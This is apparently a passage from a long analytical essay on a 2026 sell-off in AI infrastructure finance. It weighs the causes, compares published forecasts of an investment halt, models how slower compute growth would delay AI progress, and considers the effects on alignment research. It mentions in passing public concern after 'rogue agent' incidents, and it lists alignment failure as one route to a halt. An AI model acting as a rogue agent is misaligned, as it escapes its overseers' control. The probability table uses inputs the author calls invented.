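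A second article titled *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* reported that CoreWeave's bond yield had fallen to about 16% by 1 December but rose back to nearly 18% on 4 December, after the news about OpenAI. Only a day earlier, investors had competed for the company's Meta-backed loan.

### What caused the sell-off

The evidence is strongest for worry about cash flow and debt. Credit spreads rose most for companies with high debt relative to their income, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, and hardly at all for the four richest hyperscalers. Good sales did not reassure investors. Shares in the server maker HPE fell 16.3% on 24 November after it raised its forecasts, and shares in its rival Dell fell 7.2% the next day even though Dell had raised its forecasts for the third time that year.

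However, any bad news hurts heavily indebted companies most. If investors had suddenly decided that AI models would stop improving, CoreWeave's bonds would also have fallen further than Amazon's. The timing of events is therefore better evidence about the cause than the pattern of spreads, which reflects how vulnerable each borrower was.

Interest rates explain little of the fall. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 4.98% on 14 September, just before technology shares rose to a record, and 5.02% on 20 November. The yield fell slightly on the day Anthropic's shares dropped 10% in early trading. Rates also can't directly explain wider spreads, which measure the extra interest borrowers pay above the government's rate. But rates did make an already expensive investment harder to finance.

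The evidence for political causes is moderate. The Nasdaq 100 entered its correction two days after Democrats won the midterm elections, and investors expected them to make new data centres harder to approve. Projects already faced obstacles before the vote. Parekh cites counts of at least 47 large projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026 and more than 1,000 communities that had tried to restrict AI infrastructure. But CoreWeave's bonds had fallen sharply by mid-October, before the election. Fewer new data centres could even help the owners of existing ones, since customers would have fewer alternatives.

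Trouble at Nvidia contributed to the sell-off. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November during a scandal that could bring an investigation into illegal chip exports. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Its shares jumped 31%, and the S&P 500 and Nasdaq 100 had their biggest gains since April 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. The size of the reaction suggests that his absence had lowered prices, perhaps partly because so many companies depend on Nvidia's guarantees. But the sell-off began a month before he left, and CoreWeave's bonds were near record lows two days after he returned.

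Little evidence from before December suggests that doubts about the technology made funding scarcer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so its weak reception can't have started a sell-off that began in October. Three days before CoreWeave's yield neared 18%, OpenAI published figures showing that its models' prediction error was falling faster than before. Funding therefore became scarcer while models were still improving, as people who expect a financial rather than a technical crash would predict. The December report on OpenAI's revenue adds a little evidence for technical doubt, though GPT-6.2's price could also explain its weak sales.

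The case that safety fears were a cause is weaker still. Mint lists public concern about rogue agents among the pressures on Anthropic and OpenAI, but the worst incidents became public between July and September, and share prices reached a record afterwards. Investors then bid for far more Anthropic shares than were on offer, despite the warnings in its prospectus. Safety fears may have strengthened opposition to data centres, but none of the autumn price falls with known dates followed a new safety incident.

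### Whether companies cut their plans

By 4 December, the AI sell-off had not caused an industry-wide cut in spending. All four hyperscalers increased their capital expenditure in the September quarter, and forecasts for 2027 still exceeded $1 trillion. Microsoft trimmed its forecast by $5 billion, or about 3%. But these companies published their plans in October, before the worst of the sell-off.

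Smaller builders were already slowing down. SB Energy's delayed listing left it without money it needed for construction, and CoreWeave had given up one source of borrowing. S&P downgraded the bonds of another data-centre company, Edged Compute, after a delayed power line pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028. OpenAI cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to $20 billion. Some of these setbacks, such as the delayed power line, would have happened even in a calm market because lenders couldn't have prevented them.

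Morgan Stanley's analysts saw lenders separating strong borrowers from weak ones, which would leave the hyperscalers free to keep investing. But NDTV Profit reported that Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, thought lenders' growing reluctance could end the investment cycle much earlier than expected. He pointed out that US investment in software and information-processing equipment had reached 5.35% of output, above the previous peak of 4.46% in December 2000.

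Both banks have a financial interest in the outcome. Morgan Stanley was helping to sell CoreWeave's $4.3 billion loan and earns fees when AI companies borrow. Jefferies earns money from clients who trade on its advice, and its report recommended healthcare as a more sustainable investment than AI infrastructure. The spreads up to December fit Morgan Stanley's description better, but Wood's forecast was about spending that companies had not yet announced. Goldman Sachs expected the hyperscalers to borrow $420 billion in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026. If they can borrow that much at close to their current rates, investment can continue even without most of the neoclouds.

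## How likely is a halt, and how much would it slow AI?

Almost nobody has published a forecast of a halt in AI investment. Most forecasts are about a fall in share prices, which could happen while companies kept investing. If investment halted, AI would probably keep improving for a year or two on computing capacity already ordered, then improve more slowly. The most detailed model of the effect implies delays of several years, but it leaves out the work that AI now does in its own development.

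### Forecasts of a crash

In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt (2024) gave at least an 80% chance that within five years AI investment would fall by a large amount and AI shares would crash, each for at least three months. He raised the figure to 90% in October, returned to 80% in November and dropped to 40% the following February because he had underestimated how much influence technology executives would gain over the US government. By mid-March 2025 he was at 70%, citing OpenAI's losses, cheap rival models and Microsoft's cuts to its data-centre plans. He never said how large a "large reduction" had to be. A three-month dip in spending might fulfil the forecast but would be too short to count as a halt, which has to last four quarters.

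Remmelt also tried to bet on his view. In *If there turns out not to be an AI crash*, he guessed a 40% chance of a crash in 2025 alone but offered odds that implied 12.5%, because he wanted to make a profit. He eventually made a bet that would cost him $5,000 if no crash came by the end of 2026 and earn him $25,000 if one did, so he needed a probability of about 17% to break even. Under the terms he and his opponent, Marcus, set out in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a crash required two of three events: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia.

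Remmelt first put his chance of winning at about 25% and later at 12.5%, while Marcus put it at 4%. By early 2026, both developers had earned too much for Remmelt to win. But the bet was a poor test of his opinion, because he expected investment to collapse while most customers kept paying.

Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, made a narrower forecast of a 15% chance that Nvidia's shares would fall by more than half within a year. He based it on the prices of options, contracts that are worth more when traders expect larger moves in a share's price. In May 2024, those prices implied a typical yearly move of about 60%. On a logarithmic scale, a halving is a move of 0.69, about 1.2 times the typical 0.6, and a normal distribution gives a fall at least that large about 12% of the time. Standard corrections raise the figure somewhat. Nvidia's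 shares had already fallen 60% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a crash of that size need not interrupt AI development.

People also bet on an AI crash in prediction markets, where the price of a bet gives a rough probability. On Manifold, which uses play money, *AI bubble pops in 2026?* depends on falls in share prices. Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* can also be triggered by two quarters of lower venture funding and valuations, but at least three major news outlets must describe the downturn as a burst bubble or something equivalent. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, *AI bubble burst by* requires at least three events within 90 days, according to the terms in Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* The list of events includes a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares, the bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic, and a collapse in the rental price of an older Nvidia chip.

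Two forecasts are about spending itself. FutureSearch's *AI capex pullback 2026* (August 2026) gives a 13% chance of a significant pullback by the end of the year. Part of that 13% is there because a few cancelled building projects might count as a pullback even if total spending rose. Manifold's *Google, Amazon, Meta & Microsoft Total Capex for 2027* is the closest to a forecast of a halt. In February 2026, it gave a 26% chance that the four companies would spend less than $600 billion in 2027, compared with the $620 billion that RBC Wealth Management expected them to spend in 2026. But only three people had placed bets.

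| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remmelt | Large fall in AI investment and a share crash, each lasting three months | August 2029 | 70% | Slowdown or halt |
| Todd | Nvidia's shares fall by more than half | May 2025 | 15% | Repricing |
| Manifold | AI-related shares fall by 15–20% or more | End of 2026 | 25% | Repricing |
| Manifold | Shares fall 30% or venture funding shrinks, and the press calls it a burst bubble | End of 2027 | 39% | Repricing |
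| Polymarket | Three events from a list of share falls, bankruptcies and similar shocks | End of 2026 | 12% | Repricing |
| FutureSearch | Significant pullback in AI capital expenditure | End of 2026 | 13% | Slowdown |
| Manifold | Four hyperscalers spend less than $600 billion | End of 2027 | 26% | Halt, if larger training runs also go unfunded |

None of the seven forecasts matches the definition of a halt, and four mainly concern share prices. Most of the deadlines are also too early, because nobody could confirm a halt that began in January 2027 until companies published their fourth-quarter accounts in early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi may lack the right questions, and gives the AI bubble as an example of what people disagree about most.

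Other predictions give no probability. Investors quoted in Fortune's *Crystal ball will the AI bubble burst or balloon in 2026* (2026) mostly expected lower valuations and more pressure to prove returns. Where's Your Ed At's *AI Bubble 2027*, by the AI sceptic Ed Zitron, predicts that venture capital will run short and that OpenAI or Anthropic will collapse. Anthropic's stock market listing weakened that argument by giving the company a much larger source of money. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave similar forecasts of data-centre capacity in 2030, though forecasters disagreed in their written reasons about whether the construction was a bubble.

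Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, argue that the answer differs between parts of the industry. One of their measures is "residual exuberance":

residual exuberance = log(price) − log(estimated value)

The estimated value comes from forecasts of the cash a company will generate. A share that costs $200 but has an estimated value of $100 has a residual of 0.69. That alone proves little, because the forecasts may have left out a real source of growth. Wang and Chen would also look for other signs, such as explosive price rises, extreme investor enthusiasm and weak sales.

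Their review of the evidence to May 2026 found that revenue and high profit margins supported much of the value of the largest listed infrastructure companies. They saw bubble-like pricing among private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They call this "localized bubble dynamics" and give no probability or date for a crash. A bust confined to those groups would probably slow AI investment rather than halt it, since the hyperscalers do most of the spending. But Nvidia's revenue depends partly on customers in the weaker groups, so its valuation may be less secure than its recent sales suggest.

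### An estimate by routes

Without a direct forecast, a reader can estimate the chance of a halt by multiplying the probability of each possible cause by the probability that it would lead to a halt. The table does this for the period to the end of 2030. All the inputs are invented.

| Cause | Chance it happens | Chance of a halt if it does | Chance of a halt by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | 15% | 60% | 9% |
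| Alignment failure that blocks sales or training | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| Financial shock | 30% | 50% | 15% |

If the three routes to a halt are independent, the chance of a halt is 1 − (0.91 × 0.94 × 0.85), or about 27%. The missing theory of generalisation has no separate row because it would mainly affect how investors react to the other causes.

A plateau would make a financial shock more likely, so the routes are not independent. Suppose the chance of a shock is 30% overall but 60% after a plateau. Suppose a plateau leads to a halt 80% of the time with a shock and 30% of the time without one. The chance of a halt after a plateau is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, as in the table. But four-fifths of those halts also involve a financial shock, so they belong to two rows. Allowing for this overlap lowers the total from 27% to 22%.

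Other connections between the causes could raise the total. The worst alignment failures may require models more capable than developers could build after a plateau, so those two causes would seldom occur together and the chance of either would be close to the sum of their probabilities. Whatever the connections, the inputs in the table mean the total must lie between 15%, the probability of the likeliest single route, and 30%, the sum of all three.

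The total depends most on the chance that a financial shock turns into a halt. Again assuming independence, raising that chance from 20% to 80% moves the total from 20% to 35%. Making the same change to the chance that a plateau turns into a halt moves the total only from 23% to 30%. Past shocks give little guidance on which figure to choose, since US telecoms investment roughly halved after 2000 but the hyperscalers kept building through the sell-off of autumn 2026.

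The two technical routes alone give about 14%. Someone who thinks a plateau is twice as likely as the table assumes would get about 23%, so views on scaling can matter as much as views on debt.

### How slower growth in compute would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

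In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A is therefore as good as doubling the compute. Researchers improve the algorithms through experiments, which also need compute:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ is growing faster than A^β, this ratio rises and the algorithms improve faster, until E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate. From then on, the algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

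Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's compute. The time horizon then depends on two things that both grow in proportion to total compute. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute each grew at a steady rate, which implies that the effect of extra compute on the time horizon was constant too. The result is:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

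The constant c comes from past data. Suppose compute has been doubling twice a year while the time horizon has doubled every seven months. If compute then doubles only once a year, the time horizon will double every 14 months.

To test their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. In the fitted curve, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. A straight line on logarithmic axes fitted the results well over about four orders of magnitude, but the time horizon levelled off slightly for the largest models. The researchers consider the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly.

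The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth stays near its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. On that path, models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the historical trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the historical trend.

Harder milestones suffer longer delays because more of the remaining progress takes place after growth has slowed:

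delay = time left at the old pace × (old growth rate / new growth rate − 1)

If the growth rate falls to a third, a milestone that was one year away arrives two years late, and one that was four years away arrives eight years late. Models reach a given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone more. Delays grow if extra compute becomes less effective at larger scales, as the slight levelling-off suggests. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the projected delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

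OpenAI planned to keep increasing its spending throughout this period, so the forecast does not describe a halt, which would slow compute growth more. Suppose an industry with 100 units of capacity adds 100 more in one year. In a halt, it buys 70 units the next year and 50 the year after, so its total capacity still grows, by 35% and then 19%. If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, the model would predict a doubling time of about 16 months in the first year of the halt and 29 months in the second. This ignores that companies retire old chips and that new chips perform better, two effects that would partly offset each other.

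The forecast's dates now look too late. By METR's estimates, the time horizon at 50% reliability rose from 3 hours in August 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, though the second figure is very uncertain. Even if it then doubled only every seven months, it would reach a working month of about 170 hours in spring 2028, roughly five years before the forecast date of 2033. The link between compute and progress could still hold, but either compute must have grown faster than before or something outside the forecasting model must have contributed.

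### Why the delay could be shorter

The model treats compute as the only limit on research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress sustains itself without more chips. If researchers' labour is also a limit, AI could supply more of it during a halt.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model. It uses estimates for OpenAI in which labour accounts for about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic research and the company's staff grows by 60% a year. Halving the growth rate of compute then reduces the time horizon's growth rate by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly compared with compute.

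AI could shorten that delay by doing research itself. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, but AI systems raise the growth of research labour from 1.6-fold to fourfold a year. By the appendix's formula, the growth rate of the time horizon would then fall by only about 15%. This case is hypothetical and may be too optimistic, because AI systems doing research run on the same scarce chips as training runs and customers' requests, and would still need compute to test their ideas. But AI already does part of AI research, and OpenAI partly credits automation for its recent progress in pretraining, so a model that leaves out this contribution probably overstates the delay.

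The delay may also be shorter because capacity already ordered would keep arriving. In later replies to readers, Todd argued that past investment has "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. He said a cut in capital expenditure might take a couple of years to affect AI progress, and new advances could attract more investment in the meantime. One reader who had worried that lower investment and slower progress would reinforce each other thought this less likely after hearing Todd's argument.

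Contracts and half-finished buildings support Todd's view, but they protect progress less when companies build with borrowed money. Todd noted that he had found it more plausible in 2024 that share prices could crash without investment falling, because the hyperscalers could then pay for more of their spending from other businesses. The grace period could therefore be much shorter than two years for a developer that depends on neoclouds.

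### What could restart funding

Governments could support AI companies if they regarded AI as a strategic technology. Remmelt counted this among the main reasons his forecast might fail. He thought the US military could keep AI companies going, especially under threat of war, and he noted that several countries wanted to compete in AI. But in March 2025 he saw no clear sign that the US government planned to subsidise large models. The government had put no money into Stargate, the data-centre project for OpenAI that President Trump announced.

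A government would find it hard to replace private investment on the present scale, since covering even a quarter of the spending that Moody's expects in 2026 would cost $200 billion a year. Paying for a single training run would be much easier. If a government funded the next large run while commercial spending kept falling, the downturn would no longer meet the definition of a halt, though chipmakers and builders would benefit very little.

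A bust could also lower the price of chips enough to make training runs worthwhile that were too expensive before. On the earlier assumptions, $10 billion of new chips that last five years cost about $2.6 billion a year. If their owner went bankrupt after two years and a buyer paid $3 billion for them, they would cost the buyer about $1.2 billion a year for the remaining three years. A commenter on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* expects that if fewer customers rented chips from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, those companies would use the spare capacity for their own AI projects or for partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

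Cheap used chips would help developers but reduce demand for new ones, so AI progress could recover before capital expenditure did.

New methods are the most direct remedy for a plateau. Remmelt expected a crash, but thought it quite possible that some research team would develop a design that needs less data and compute, because researchers disappointed by scaling would look for alternatives. But a better method would not immediately help a company that could not repay its loans. Earlier industries recovered at very different speeds. US telecoms investment partly returned within a few years, while British railway investment returned only in the 1860s. The cause of a halt would probably affect how long it lasted at least as much as its size would.

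### Whether a halt would help alignment research

People who want slower AI development see a halt as an opportunity. Researchers would have more time to understand existing models before developers built stronger ones. One commenter on Remmelt's post suggested that AI researchers who lost their jobs could move into safety work if their skills suited it. Another proposed using the lull in industry lobbying to pass controls on large models and negotiate international treaties. Remmelt favoured requiring approval before a company could sell a model, with independent auditors checking its safety tests.

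Todd expects a share crash to damage safety work in several ways, even if it also delays the most dangerous systems. Many donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies. If a donor has $80 million in AI shares and $20 million in other assets, a 60% fall in the shares and a 20% fall in the rest would leave $48 million. Charities that depend on the donor would have to cut projects while other donors were also losing money.

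The damage to credibility could last longer. Todd thinks the public might dismiss people who had warned about AI as alarmists who fell for a bubble, and that governments would feel less urgency to act. He doesn't think that reaction would be rational. A 50% fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, but it would hardly change his view of how much effort should go into safety.

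Greg Colbourn, a commenter on Todd's article, argued that donors who profit from AI companies have a conflict of interest and may hesitate to support measures that would slow those companies. Todd shared some of this concern but pointed out that AI shares would gain most if AI advanced quickly, which is when safety work would need the most money. Donors holding those shares would be poorer in a halt, when safety work might be less urgent.

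Some argue that alignment research made little progress until it had capable language models to study, and that it would stagnate again if development stopped. This argument is weaker for a halt than for the years before such models existed, because researchers could still study today's models, and much of that work is unfinished. It is stronger for the problem of supervising systems smarter than people, because without funding to build such systems, researchers couldn't test solutions on them.

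Progress might also speed up when investment returned. If researchers kept finding better algorithms during a halt but lacked the money to use them at scale, developers could later apply several years of ideas at once. They would have less time to study each new model than if progress had been steady. A halt would be less dangerous in this way than a legal limit on training that left chip production untouched, because companies would buy fewer chips during a halt and have less idle hardware to train on afterwards.

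The cause of the halt would also affect whether developers kept funding alignment research. If models had become too unreliable to sell, developers would need that research to win back customers and would probably protect its budget. After a plateau or a debt crisis, they would have less reason to spend scarce money and chips on problems that only more capable models would have.
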